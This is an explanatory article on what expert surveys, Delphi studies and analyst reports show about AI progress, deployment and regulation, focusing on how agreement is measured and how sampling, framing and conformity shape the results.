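# Do experts agree on the pace, deployment and regulation of AI? What surveys and analyst reports show

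## What are the three claims, and who is asked about them?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs work people associate with thinking, such as writing, translating or programming. Nobody can observe its future, and few people see more than a small part of what is happening now, so governments, companies and journalists rely heavily on expert opinion. Three claims recur in reports that gather such opinion: innovation in AI is accelerating, organisations are replacing limited trials with working deployment, and regulation will shape what gets built. Reports often add that experts agree on all three.

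The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), the ninth yearly review of the field from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), makes versions of the first two claims. It says AI capability "is accelerating and reaching more people than ever", puts adoption among organisations at 88%, and describes clinical tools moving from pilot programmes to broader use. Its view of regulation is gloomier, with governance frameworks struggling to match the pace of the technology. That differs from the third claim, that rules shape products, though the two are often made together.

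Polls of AI experts date back to at least 1972, when sixty-seven British and American computer scientists estimated how long it would take to build a machine with adult human intelligence. The AI pioneer Donald Michie published their answers the following year. Little else is known about the method, and it is unclear whether Michie ran the poll himself, according to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*. Another poll took place in July 2006 at a Dartmouth College conference, held partly to celebrate the college's 1956 summer project on AI (Moor, *The Dartmouth College Artificial Intelligence Conference*, 2006). Participants voted with wireless devices on when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 answers, 41% were "more than fifty years" and another 41% were "never". Müller and Bostrom later published the figures in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*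 (2016). Many of the voters were probably students, according to AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey*. Two small conference polls followed in 2009 and 2011, with 21 and 35 respondents, and Müller and Bostrom collected 170 answers in 2012 and 2013. The series of large surveys began in 2016, when AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. It repeated the survey in 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 survey, described by Grace, Stewart and colleagues in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), had 2,778 respondents, more than any earlier survey of AI researchers. The 2024 results had not been published as of October 2025, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods.

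### What each claim leaves open

Whether AI progress is fast, whether it is speeding up and whether it should speed up are separate questions, and people often confuse the first two. Stanford HAI reports that performance on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI models fix faults in real software, rose from 60% to nearly 100% of the human baseline in a single year. That is fast, but it shows acceleration only if the previous year's gain was smaller. The same test can't show acceleration the year after, because scores near the ceiling have little room to rise. This is one reason to ask researchers, since someone who has worked in a field for years can compare two periods even when the standard tests no longer separate good systems from better ones. A researcher who is sure that progress has sped up may still wish it hadn't.

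The claim about deployment conflates use, scale and profit. A company "uses AI" if one team drafts its emails with a chatbot. It has AI in production only when regular work depends on the system after any trial has ended, and it is scaling AI when it extends the system across the organisation. These measures can give very different figures. Stanford HAI puts adoption at 88%, but reports that deployment of AI agents, systems that plan and carry out several steps of a task on their own, remains in single digits across nearly all business functions. Profit is a separate measure. FM magazine's *Companies' financial value from AI holds firm in 2026* (2026) reports that mere experimentation is becoming less common, but that most enterprises cannot yet see their productivity gains reflected in earnings.

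Whether regulation changes what organisations do is the easiest question to answer, because a compliance officer can list the products the company altered or dropped. Whether the rules slowed the company down is much harder to establish, because that requires a comparison with how the same company would have done without them. Whether regulation can keep up with the technology is a question more about governments than companies. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, surveyed 350 experts in 2026, and their top concerns included regulatory capture, in which AI laboratories gain power over the governments meant to oversee them. Rules written under capture would still shape what gets built, but in the laboratories' favour, so someone can believe both that regulation matters a great deal and that it is failing. The answers will also vary by country. In 2025, the first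 prohibitions of the European Union's AI Act took effect while the United States moved towards deregulation.

### Facts, forecasts and preferences

Some of these questions call for facts, some for forecasts and some for preferences. Researchers saw early on that they had to separate these. In *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973) ran a Delphi study, which surveys a chosen panel of experts in several anonymous rounds, usually with feedback in between. They asked the panel when various AI products would reach the prototype and commercial stages, and separately whether the uses of those products were possible and whether they were desirable.

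Modern questionnaires still mix all three claims. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the 2023 survey, includes questions on whether progress in a respondent's own area was faster in the first or the second half of their time there, when AI will be able to do particular tasks, and what pace of progress over the next five years would leave the respondent most optimistic for humanity. An article that calls all of this "what experts think about the pace of AI" loses the distinction between these questions, which is the most useful part of the design.

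The distinction matters because the answers go wrong in different ways. A report of fact may be wrong because the respondent misremembers or has a narrow view, but a record somewhere could in principle correct it. A forecast can't be checked until its date arrives. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* contains forecasts precise enough to check, such as panellists' predictions of the best accuracy any AI system would reach in 2026 and by the end of 2030 on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. A preference can't be tested this way, so if nine in ten researchers said they wanted slower progress, that would be evidence only of what researchers want.

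McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), the consulting firm's yearly survey of companies, found that fewer organisations had shrunk their workforce because of AI than respondents had predicted. The share who expected such a reduction in the previous year's survey was about double the share who now report one. A reader who took the forecast as fact would therefore have overstated how many organisations shrank.

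### What each kind of respondent can know

In these surveys, an AI researcher is usually someone who has recently published at a leading AI conference or journal. These researchers often know their subfield very well, but they may not have worked in it for long. The median respondent in the survey by Grace and colleagues had spent five years in their area, so comparing the first and second halves of that time means comparing two periods of about two and a half years. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting, and may know little about the non-technical factors that influence the technology. For example, someone who publishes on image recognition may not know how hospitals buy software.

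Researchers' views also vary with where they work. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, some at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and others at universities. The academics were more sceptical about explosive growth. One possible reason is that they have less access to information about the models, since industry now produces over 90% of notable models and increasingly withholds the details of how it built them. Another is that people inside a company have a stake in its success. The interviews don't show which reason matters more, but access probably doesn't explain the whole difference. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation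 RAND, found that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

Forecasting panels try to make up for researchers' lack of practice in putting numbers on uncertain events. The best known on AI is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year project of the Forecasting Research Institute. As Wladawsky-Berger (2025) describes it, LEAP collects probability estimates from computer scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and economists, and compares them with those of the public and of superforecasters. Superforecasters have a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments, but are usually not AI specialists. It is hard to tell how far their skill carries over to AI because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, few AI forecasts have known outcomes against which to measure a forecaster.

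Executives know one company, and in a large company perhaps only one part of it. They can say whether their department runs an AI system every day, but are much less able to say whether their industry does. Two managers in the same firm may also disagree about whether a project still counts as a pilot. Industry analysts, employed by research or advisory firms such as Gartner to study a technology market, see many companies, but mostly those that buy the firm's advice or sell the technology. A company with no interest in AI has little reason to pay for a briefing on it.

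Statistical offices, such as the US Census Bureau and the European Union's Eurostat, survey businesses directly. They draw their samples from official business registers, so small firms with no particular interest in AI are included. The questionnaires have to be simple, which makes it easier to establish whether a business uses AI than how much it depends on AI.

So no group can speak to all three claims from experience. For each question, the table lists the kind of answer it requires and the people who come closest to first-hand knowledge.

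| Question | Kind of answer | Who comes closest to knowing |
|---|---|---|
| Is AI progress fast? | Fact | Researchers, each for a subfield |
| Is it speeding up? | Fact about the past, forecast about the future | Researchers with several years in one subfield; forecasting panels for the future |
| Should it speed up? | Preference | No group has special authority |
| Do firms use AI? | Fact | Executives for one company, statistical offices for an economy |
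| Has it left the pilot stage? | Fact, once someone defines the stages | Executives |
| Does it pay? | Fact, usually in part an estimate | Executives with access to the accounts |
| Does regulation change what organisations do? | Fact | Managers and compliance staff |
| Does it slow them? | Estimate against an unseen alternative | Nobody directly |
| Can it keep up? | Forecast | Nobody yet; policy researchers can offer informed judgement |

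### The vocabulary of surveys

A sample is the set of people whose answers are used to represent a larger group. Grace and colleagues wanted to describe researchers who had published in 2022 at any of six leading AI venues. They collected about 21,800 names and tried to invite everyone whose email address they could find. The total number of respondents in a survey is rarely the number behind a particular result. To keep the survey short, Grace and colleagues put most questions to a random subset of the 2,778 respondents, so one question about human-level AI had 1,714 usable answers and a very similar one had 774.

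The response rate is the share of those invited who answer. In the same survey, 18,459 invitations reached a working address and 2,778 people replied, a rate of 15%. AI Impacts cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was higher, at 26%, but the expected rate for mailings to more than 20,000 people was lower, at about 10%.

Even a very low response rate biases a survey only if the people who don't reply differ from those who do, a problem called non-response bias. Zhang and colleagues (2022) reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* that the machine-learning researchers who answered their 2019 survey had lower citation scores, and worked in universities more often, than those who did not. Suppose 15% of those invited reply and 70% of them agree with a statement, but only 60% of the others would have agreed. The true figure is 0.15 × 70 + 0.85 × 60, or 61.5%, so the survey overstates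 agreement by 8.5 percentage points.

Results can also be skewed when some groups respond at higher rates than others. Müller and Bostrom received replies from 65% of the participants at two conferences on artificial general intelligence, whom they describe as committed to that goal, but from only 10% of a Greek professional association. The conference participants made up a fifth of the people invited and over two fifths of those who answered. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely than average to respond, and those who did respond expected human-level machines sooner, so a perfectly representative survey would probably have produced somewhat earlier dates. AI Impacts had tried to limit the problem by paying respondents, sending reminders and describing the topic in the invitation only as the future of AI progress.

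Weighting means counting some survey answers more heavily than others after they are collected, to correct for an unbalanced sample. McKinsey's 2026 survey had 1,719 responses from 97 countries. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that the firm weighted them by each country's contribution to world economic output. If a country accounts for 10% of that output but only 5% of the replies, each of its replies counts double. This corrects the mix of countries but not the mix of companies within each country, so if AI enthusiasts are more likely to respond, the weighted result will still overrepresent them.

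Last, a framing effect is a change in answers caused by a question's wording or format rather than its subject. Grace and colleagues randomly divided their respondents into two halves. One half received fixed probabilities and estimated the number of years until machines would have, for example, an even chance of outperforming humans at every task. The other half received fixed dates, such as ten or twenty years ahead, and estimated the probability. Grace and colleagues calculated an even chance after 17 years from the first half's answers and after 34 years from the second half's, although random assignment should have made the two groups' underlying opinions much the same.

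## How is agreement among experts measured?

To claim that experts agree, a researcher has to choose a group of experts, a question and a rule for how much agreement is enough. The rule often gets the least attention, although it can determine whether the same answers count as agreement.

In October 2023, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Respondents had to assume any change in speed would affect all projects equally, so they could set aside the worry that a slowdown would hold back only the more cautious laboratories. Of those who answered, 5% chose "much slower", 30% "somewhat slower", 27% "current speed", 23% "somewhat faster" and 16% "much faster". These figures add up to 101% because of rounding, so any further calculation has to divide by 101.

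### Thresholds and measures of spread

The simplest rule is a threshold. If *a* out of *n* respondents give a certain answer, there is consensus when *a*/*n* reaches a chosen minimum, such as 75%. On the question about pace, the most popular option has only 30%. Combining neighbouring options gives larger shares, but the analyst has to choose which ones to combine. About 39% of respondents preferred faster progress and 35% slower, so neither direction has a majority. But 79% chose one of the three middle options, which all keep progress fairly close to its current speed. That share passes a 75% threshold and just misses an 80% one. From the same data, a newspaper could accurately report either that researchers are split over the pace of AI or that nearly four in five want no drastic change.

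Measures of spread use all the answers, so each option first needs a number. If the options run from 1 for "much slower" to 5 for "much faster", and *p*ₖ is the share of respondents who chose option *k*, the mean is *m* = Σ *k* × *p*ₖ. Here it is 3.15, slightly above the 3 for "current speed". Only 27% of researchers chose the current speed, so the mean doesn't show that most of them hold a moderate view. Very different groups can have the same mean, as two invented groups show.

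| Group | Much slower | Somewhat slower | Current speed | Somewhat faster | Much faster | Mean | Interquartile range | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, October 2023 | 5% | 30% | 27% | 23% | 16% | 3.15 | 2 | 1.33 |
| Invented group, near agreement | 0% | 0% | 85% | 15% | 0% | 3.15 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Invented group, two camps | 40% | 0% | 0% | 25% | 35% | 3.15 | 4 | 3.23 |

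The interquartile range is Q3 − Q1, where Q1 and Q3 are the answers a quarter and three quarters of the way up when all the answers are ordered from lowest to highest. For the researchers, Q1 is "somewhat slower" (2) and Q3 is "somewhat faster" (4), so the range is 4 − 2 = 2. According to *Use of Delphi in health sciences research*, a common definition of consensus on a five-point scale is a range of 1, which the answers to this question don't meet.

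The interquartile range is easy to interpret, and a few extreme answers barely affect it, but even many extreme answers may leave it unchanged. If every researcher who chose "much faster" had chosen "somewhat faster" instead, the range would still be 2. On a short scale, the range also changes in jumps. If 10% of all respondents had chosen "current speed" instead of "somewhat slower", it would have dropped from 2 to 1 and the question would have passed.

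Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, σ² = Σ *p*ₖ × (*k* − *m*)². On a five-point scale it runs from 0, when everyone gives the same answer, to 4, when half the group is at each end. It would be 2 if answers were spread evenly across all five options, so the researchers' 1.33 is closer to an even spread than to full agreement. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, is 1.16 scale points. Unlike the interquartile range, variance responds to the extremes, and moving the "much faster" answers down one step would reduce it to 0.88. But variance treats the options as equally spaced, and a respondent may think "much faster" is a long way from "somewhat faster".

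Pairwise agreement, the proportion of all possible pairs of respondents who gave the same answer, avoids that assumption. Birko, Dove and Özdemir (2015) include it among the measures they compare in *Evaluation of Nine Consensus Indices in Delphi Foresight Research*. In a large group it is close to Σ *p*ₖ², where *p*ₖ is the share of respondents who chose option *k*, which is 24% for the question about pace. Five equally popular options would give 20%, so two researchers picked at random agree on the exact option only slightly more often than if they had answered at random.

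A threshold usually measures how many people agree with a statement, whereas the interquartile range, the variance and pairwise agreement measure how closely people agree with one another. If every member of a panel strongly rejected a proposal, the variance would be zero, showing perfect agreement among the members even though none of them supported the proposal.

### The Delphi method

The most explicit rules for consensus come from Delphi studies. Dalkey and Helmer developed the method at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, according to *The COMET Handbook*, a guide for medical researchers. Firschein and colleagues applied it to AI products in 1973, and researchers have since used it for AI governance in Europe. Panellists answer anonymously and never need to meet, which prevents a senior or forceful person from dominating the discussion. But Schifano and Niederberger (2025) point out in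 *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus* that researchers don't draw the panel at random. Agreement among 75% of a panel therefore doesn't mean that 75% of the field agrees.

Barrios, Guilera and colleagues (2020), in *Consensus in the Delphi method*, describe a typical sequence of rounds. They ran five parallel studies on schizophrenia, one per health profession, with 777 participants in total. In the first round, participants answered six open questions about how the illness affects people's functioning. The researchers matched the answers to categories in an international classification and kept the categories that at least 5% of a panel had mentioned. In the second round, each participant judged between 160 and 184 categories as relevant or not relevant to assessing and treating patients. In the third round, participants saw their own earlier answers and the percentage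 of the panel that had called each category relevant, and could then keep or change their answers.

Other studies give panellists more than percentages as feedback, such as the median, a measure of spread or written comments. *An introduction to Delphi studies and consensus methods for genetic counselors* notes that some researchers pass on every comment, while others pass on only those from people who gave especially high or low ratings.

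After the last round of a Delphi study, the researchers check whether the answers meet their definition of consensus. Schifano and Niederberger reviewed 287 health studies published between 2018 and April 2021 and found that 81% defined consensus as a percentage of agreement. The cut-offs ranged from 40% to 100%, with a median of 75%. The most common were 70% (87 studies), 80% (67) and 75% (49). Diamond, Grant and colleagues (2014) had found the same median in a random sample of 100 Delphi studies from 2000 to 2009. Of those studies, 98 set out to assess consensus, but only 72 defined it, and only 64 did so in advance. One review summarised in *Delphi Technique in Health Sciences* found a cut-off as low as 20%.

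The 75% threshold for consensus is a convention, with no mathematical reason to prefer it to 70% or 80%. It limits what researchers can claim only if they choose it before they see the answers. Someone who already had the data on the preferred pace of AI and wanted to announce a consensus could do so by choosing the 75% threshold and combining the three middle options.

Even when researchers set a threshold in advance, the result can still depend on the length of the scale and which points they count as agreement. In 45% of the studies that Schifano and Niederberger reviewed, the researchers counted two or more neighbouring points on the scale as agreement, and in 12% it was unclear which points they had counted. Schifano and Niederberger also cite an experiment that compared scales of three, five and nine points, all with a 75% threshold. The nine-point scale produced the most consensus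 and the five-point scale the least, but the number of points that counted as agreement also differed between the scales.

### Does feedback bring insight or conformity?

Agreement often increases from one Delphi round to the next. In a worked example in *An exploration of the use of simple statistics to measure consensus*, the share of panellists who strongly agreed with a statement rose from 50% to 67% over three rounds, and the standard deviation of their importance ratings fell from 1.97 to 1.17. One explanation is that panellists learn from each other. For example, a doctor may not have considered how a symptom affects someone's job until a social worker mentions it. In *Vicarious thinking*, Fish and colleagues recommend a Delphi survey over a single questionnaire when the purpose is to build consensus on which outcomes medical trials should measure.

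Nasa, Schultz and Battaglini (2026) point out in *The Same Instrument, Differently Tuned?* that a Delphi questionnaire is designed to generate agreement, and that even anonymous panellists can feel pressure from a visible majority. This matters when the purpose is to find out whether experts already agree, because a high final percentage may reflect the procedure as much as the experts' own judgement.

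Simple arithmetic shows how large that effect could be. Birko and colleagues model conformity with the rule

new rating = *c* × group mean + (1 − *c*) × old rating

where *c* is 0 for a person who never budges and 1 for a person who adopts the group's view completely. Suppose a Delphi study had put the question about the pace of AI to the same researchers, and that all of them moved halfway towards the overall mean (*c* = 0.5). Someone at 5 would move to about 4.1. Each distance from the mean would halve, so the variance would shrink to a quarter, from 1.33 to 0.33, and another round would take it to 0.08. The mean would still be 3.15. The panel would now appear to agree, although nobody had offered a single argument about AI.

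Birko and colleagues ran a more realistic version, in which simulated experts started with random ratings on a ten-point scale and moved towards the nearest cluster of opinion. As *c* varied from 0 to 1, pairwise agreement changed by up to 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the share choosing the most popular rating changed by up to 0.43. The interquartile range seems safer because it changed by only 0.08 of its possible length, but it also depended most on the size of the panel, changing by 0.40 as the number of experts varied from 6 to 50.

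Real panellists change their ratings less readily than this. In the schizophrenia studies, participants left 89% of their ratings unchanged between the second and third rounds. When at least 75% of the panel had called a category relevant, that share usually rose in the next round, and when fewer had, it usually fell. The odds of a rise were about fifteen times as high for categories that had reached 75% as for those that hadn't. If other panels behave the same way, feedback will widen small differences, so a proposal with 78% support will end up well above the threshold and one with 72% will fall further below it.

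Barrios and colleagues take this as evidence that people are drawn to a majority only when it is strong. The evidence that feedback had an effect would be stronger if some participants had answered the third round without it, since people may also change their answers simply because they are asked again. The task may explain part of the pattern too, because participants had to keep the final list as short as possible and so had a good reason to drop categories with weak support. The turning point at 75% might therefore be different for a question about AI policy.

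Barrios and colleagues also cite Rowe and Wright, who found that panellists changed their opinions less after reading other people's reasons than after seeing statistics such as the median. This fits poorly with the view that feedback changes opinions mainly by giving panellists insight, because reasons should give more insight than a statistic.

Agreement can also grow without anyone changing their mind. Panellists who disagree with the majority may be more likely to drop out, and the final percentage includes only those who stay. The schizophrenia studies lost 149 of their 777 participants after the first round. Schifano and Niederberger raise the possibility that others go along with the majority just to end the questionnaires.

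The first round of a Delphi study is usually the better evidence of what experts thought before they saw one another's answers, while the last round is evidence of what the remaining panellists would accept afterwards. Nasa and colleagues want researchers to report the items that never reach consensus as carefully as those that do, since persistent disagreement often marks questions that need more research.

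### What researchers think their colleagues believe

Delphi feedback is new to panellists only if they didn't already know what the group thought. Experts often say things like "most people in the field believe this", and journalists often quote them. A survey can test whether they are right by asking each respondent for an opinion and then for a prediction of the percentage of colleagues who share it. The field's error is the average prediction minus the actual percentage. For example, 39% of the AI researchers in 2023 preferred faster progress. If they had guessed on average that 60% of their colleagues did, they would have overestimated support for faster progress by 21 percentage points.

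*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. In May and June 2022, respondents were shown about 30 controversial statements. They could agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree or disagree with each one. There was no neutral option, but they could say that a question was ill-posed or that they knew too little to answer. They then predicted what share of active researchers would agree, choosing one of five bands such as 40–60%.

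The researchers misjudged one another's views on many issues. A large majority disagreed that larger versions of existing techniques, with all the computing power and data that might become available this century, could solve practically any important real-world problem in NLP. Respondents had expected this idea to be much more popular. They also overestimated how many colleagues thought benchmarks were useful, and greatly underestimated support for borrowing more ideas from neighbouring fields, which a large majority wanted.

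Michael and colleagues suggest that researchers get a distorted picture of their field because they mostly talk to people like themselves, and because social media amplifies voices that are already prominent or controversial. As a result, a young researcher may avoid a topic because they wrongly believe reviewers will dismiss it, and others may argue at length for a position that most readers already hold. The field really was divided on other statements. Respondents split almost exactly in half over whether language models could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

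The errors may be smaller or larger than they appear. Respondents were predicting the views of all 6,323 people who had written at least two papers for the field's main venues in the previous three years. Michael and colleagues compared those predictions with the answers of the 327 who took part, about 5%. Of these, 58% were based in the United States, compared with 35% of the members of the field's professional association. Some of the apparent misjudgement could therefore be accurate guesses about colleagues who didn't respond. The survey also took place before ChatGPT's release, so it is a poor guide to what language researchers now think about scale. It does show that an expert's impression of the consensus in a field is weak evidence that the consensus exists.

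### Disagreement and uncertainty

A survey that records one answer per person can't distinguish people who disagree from people who are unsure. The answers about the preferred pace of AI could have come from researchers with firm, conflicting views. They could also have come from researchers who were all torn in the same way, each inclined 5% towards "much slower", 30% towards "somewhat slower" and so on, and who picked an answer on a whim. Both cases would produce the same percentages and the same variance of 1.33, even though the researchers in the second case wouldn't disagree with each other.

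To separate the two, a survey has to ask each person for a range of possibilities with probabilities attached. The total variance then splits into two parts:

V(*Y*) = E[V(*Y* | *I*)] + V(E[*Y* | *I*])

Here *Y* is the outcome, *I* is the individual expert, V is the variance and E is the average. The first part is the average of the experts' own variances, which measures uncertainty. The second is the variance of their central estimates, which measures disagreement. Suppose one economist expects growth of 2% and another expects 3%, each with a standard deviation of one percentage point. Uncertainty contributes 1 and disagreement contributes 0.25, so disagreement makes up a fifth of the total variance.

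*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) used a survey to find out what experts disagree about. Karger and colleagues, several of whom work at the Forecasting Research Institute, designed the survey so that it could test Cunningham's 2025 argument that forecasters differ over the economic future mainly because they expect different rates of AI progress, and that they largely agree on the economics.

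A survey run between October 2025 and February 2026 collected forecasts from 69 economists, 27 people in the AI industry, 25 AI policy specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. It took about eight hours on average, and the experts received $100 an hour. The survey described three scenarios for what AI could do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI could handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it could handle almost all such jobs that take five days. In the rapid one, it would surpass people at most mental and physical tasks. The scenarios covered only what AI could do, because rules or habits might delay its use.

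Respondents gave each scenario a probability. They then forecast growth in US gross domestic product (GDP) and other economic measures, first overall and then on the assumption that each scenario came true. For the overall forecast and the rapid scenario they also gave a low and a high figure, from which Karger and colleagues estimated each person's uncertainty. The analysis combined the slow and moderate scenarios and divided the variance into four parts:

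V(*Y*) = E[V(*Y* | *R*, *I*)] + E[V(E[*Y* | *R*, *I*] | *R*)] + E[V(E[*Y* | *R*] | *I*)] + V(E[E[*Y* | *R*] | *I*])

*R* indicates whether progress is rapid. The table lists the four parts, in the same order, for the economists' forecasts of annual GDP growth in the five years to 2030.

| Part of the variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth, even if the pace of AI progress were known | 78.7% |
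| Disagreement between economists about growth at a given pace of AI progress | 16.1% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about whether AI progress will be rapid | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about whether AI progress will be rapid | 0.3% |

Most of the variance therefore comes from uncertainty, and the rest comes from disagreement. About 98% of that disagreement concerns the economic effects of AI and 2% concerns its progress, the opposite of what Cunningham had argued. The pattern was the same among AI specialists and superforecasters. Disagreement about effects accounted for 14.3% and 10.8% of the variance, respectively, and disagreement about progress accounted for 0.5% in each group.

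Despite the 0.3%, economists disagree about how likely rapid AI progress is. A quarter of them gave it a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. That difference hardly affects their forecasts of economic growth, because they expect rapid progress to add only about one percentage point a year. Raising the chance from 6.7% to 20% therefore adds little more than a tenth of a point to expected annual growth.

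The study's results from LEAP, the institute's separate panel, also fit this. LEAP's experts took a shorter version of the survey in February 2026. They considered rapid progress more likely, but their economic forecasts were much the same.

But the 0.3% figure is probably too low, because combining the slow and moderate scenarios hides some of the disagreement about progress. A quarter of the economists put the chance of slow progress at about 17% or less, and a quarter put it at 60% or more. Their median growth forecasts were 2.0% for the slow scenario and 2.6% for the moderate one, so the difference between a 17% and a 60% chance of slow progress could shift expected growth by around a quarter of a percentage point. The analysis counts this difference as disagreement about effects, but it is too small to reverse the result, since the disagreement about effects corresponds to a standard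 deviation of about 0.6 points.

Karger and colleagues acknowledge a related problem. Each scenario combines many abilities, from research to robotics, so two people who forecast growth under "rapid progress" may have pictured different machines. Karger and colleagues consider the effect small because most respondents who departed from the description did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in mental tasks and slower progress in robotics. The sample is a bigger limitation, because only about 3% of the experts contacted completed the survey, and those who expect the most extreme progress may be missing. Cunningham's explanation could still be right for their disagreement with everyone else.

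Agreement on a forecast also doesn't guarantee agreement on policy. The median economist expected annual growth of 2.5% in the years to 2030 and the median member of the public expected 2.4%, but 57.1% of the public supported a government job guarantee and only 13.7% of the economists did. The economists' favourite policy, supported by 71.8% of them, was retraining for workers who lose their jobs to automation. Karger and colleagues call it the "consensus favorite", which is accurate if consensus requires 70% support but not if it requires 75%.

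## Do AI researchers report that progress is accelerating?

Most of them do, but the direct evidence comes from a single survey question. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers which area of AI they had worked in for longest, and whether it had progressed faster in the first or the second half of their time there. Grace and colleagues report that in all three surveys, more researchers chose the second half than the first.

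| Survey | Second half faster | First half faster | Neither | Second half, among those who picked a half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 67% | 10% | 23% | 87% |
| 2022 | 56% | 18% | 26% | 76% |
| 2023 | 60% | 17% | 23% | 78% |

Whether this amounts to consensus depends on whether you count the respondents who picked neither half. With them included, 60% is well short of the 75% that Delphi researchers often require, but without them all three rounds meet that threshold, though 2022 only just does. Grace and colleagues take the answers as a sign that AI progress has accelerated over the respondents' careers, which is reasonable but depends on who replied and what they had in mind when they compared the two halves.

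### Who replied

The 2016 and 2022 surveys went to people who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two large machine-learning conferences. In 2022, AI Impacts contacted a random half of the previous year's authors, because it was sharing the addresses with another survey, and 738 people (17%) replied. In 2023 it added four venues and contacted everyone it could reach. Authors from the original two conferences made up 58% of the 2,778 respondents and answered much as the others did, so the broader sample probably doesn't explain the changes between rounds. *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* points out that the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues reworded many questions and changed the definition of human-level AI, so it doesn't fit into the series.

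In October 2025, AI Impacts had still not published the 2024 round of its survey, so the newest available answers on acceleration were two years old. Newer surveys of AI researchers don't necessarily include a question about acceleration. In one that Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, but this doesn't show whether they think progress is accelerating.

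In 2023, AI Impacts tested whether payment would get more researchers to answer its survey by offering $50 to 5% of those on its list and nothing to another 5%. The group offered payment replied at a substantially higher rate, so AI Impacts then extended the offer to everyone. Payment helps because it attracts people who have no strong views on the subject. The questionnaire took about 16 minutes, and 95% of those who started it finished, compared with 73% in 2022.

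To check for bias, Grace and colleagues compared public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were also less likely to reply. Most of these traits were not significantly associated with when someone expected human-level AI. But the check covered only forecasts and views on AI's impact, not the question about the two halves of a career. The shortage of industry researchers could matter more for that question, because they see their companies' newest models before anyone else does.

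Another weakness is that the invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress. Leaving out the risks of AI keeps worry about extinction from influencing who takes part, but excitement about the speed of the field can still influence it. Sarma and colleagues warn that expert surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential.

This effect would erase the majority if researchers who had seen a speed-up were 1.5 times as likely to reply as everyone else. The reported 60% is the same as odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5, and dividing by 1.5 gives even odds, or a true share of 50%. It would take a much larger effect to cancel the lead of the second half over the first. People who had seen a speed-up would have to be 60/17, or about 3.5, times as likely to reply as people who had seen a slowdown. In a discussion of the survey's findings on risk, under the online summary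 *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, one commenter said that even a twofold effect would be surprising with an invitation this vague. A twofold effect would be a little less surprising for a question about progress, but 3.5 is still a lot.

### What people compare when they compare two halves

Careers differ in length, so respondents were comparing different periods. Someone who had spent twenty years in an area by October 2023 was comparing 2003–2013 with 2013–2023. Someone with five years, the median, was comparing the period up to spring 2021 with the period since. If an area sped up once, in 2012, and then progressed at a steady rate, the first person would truthfully report a speed-up and the second would truthfully report none. But an old speed-up can't explain the whole 2023 result. Even if every respondent with more than five years' experience had reported a speed-up, they would account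 for only about 50 of the 60 percentage points. The other 10 must come from people with five years' experience or less.

For the same reason, the three rounds don't show that progress accelerated continuously from 2011 to 2023. For a typical respondent in 2023, the first half began in late 2018, more than two years after the 2016 survey, so they couldn't say whether 2019 was faster than 2015. The percentages also measure only how many people noticed a speed-up, not its size. The fall from 67% to 56% between 2016 and 2022 might mean that fewer areas were speeding up, or that more of them were speeding up too little to notice.

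The 60% is also a share of researchers, not of research areas. If a third of the respondents worked on language models, that area would account for a third of the result, while a small field that had stalled might contribute two or three people. Popular areas tend to be doing well. People leave areas that aren't, and the survey doesn't invite those who have stopped publishing at the leading conferences. The question limits this problem by asking about the area a person has worked in for longest. A researcher who spent six years on an unsuccessful method and then two on language models should still answer about the method.

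AI Impacts left respondents to decide what "progress" meant, and their choice of measure can change the answer. Suppose a speech recogniser got 40% of words wrong at the start of someone's career, 20% at the midpoint and 10% at the end. Its progress halved in percentage points but stayed constant as a ratio. Or suppose the longest programming task an AI system could finish grew from 15 minutes to one hour and then to four hours. It quadrupled in both halves, but the gain was 45 minutes in the first half and three hours in the second. A researcher who measures progress in hours will report acceleration, while one who measures it in doublings will report a steady pace. Some of the 60% may therefore have been describing steady exponential growth.

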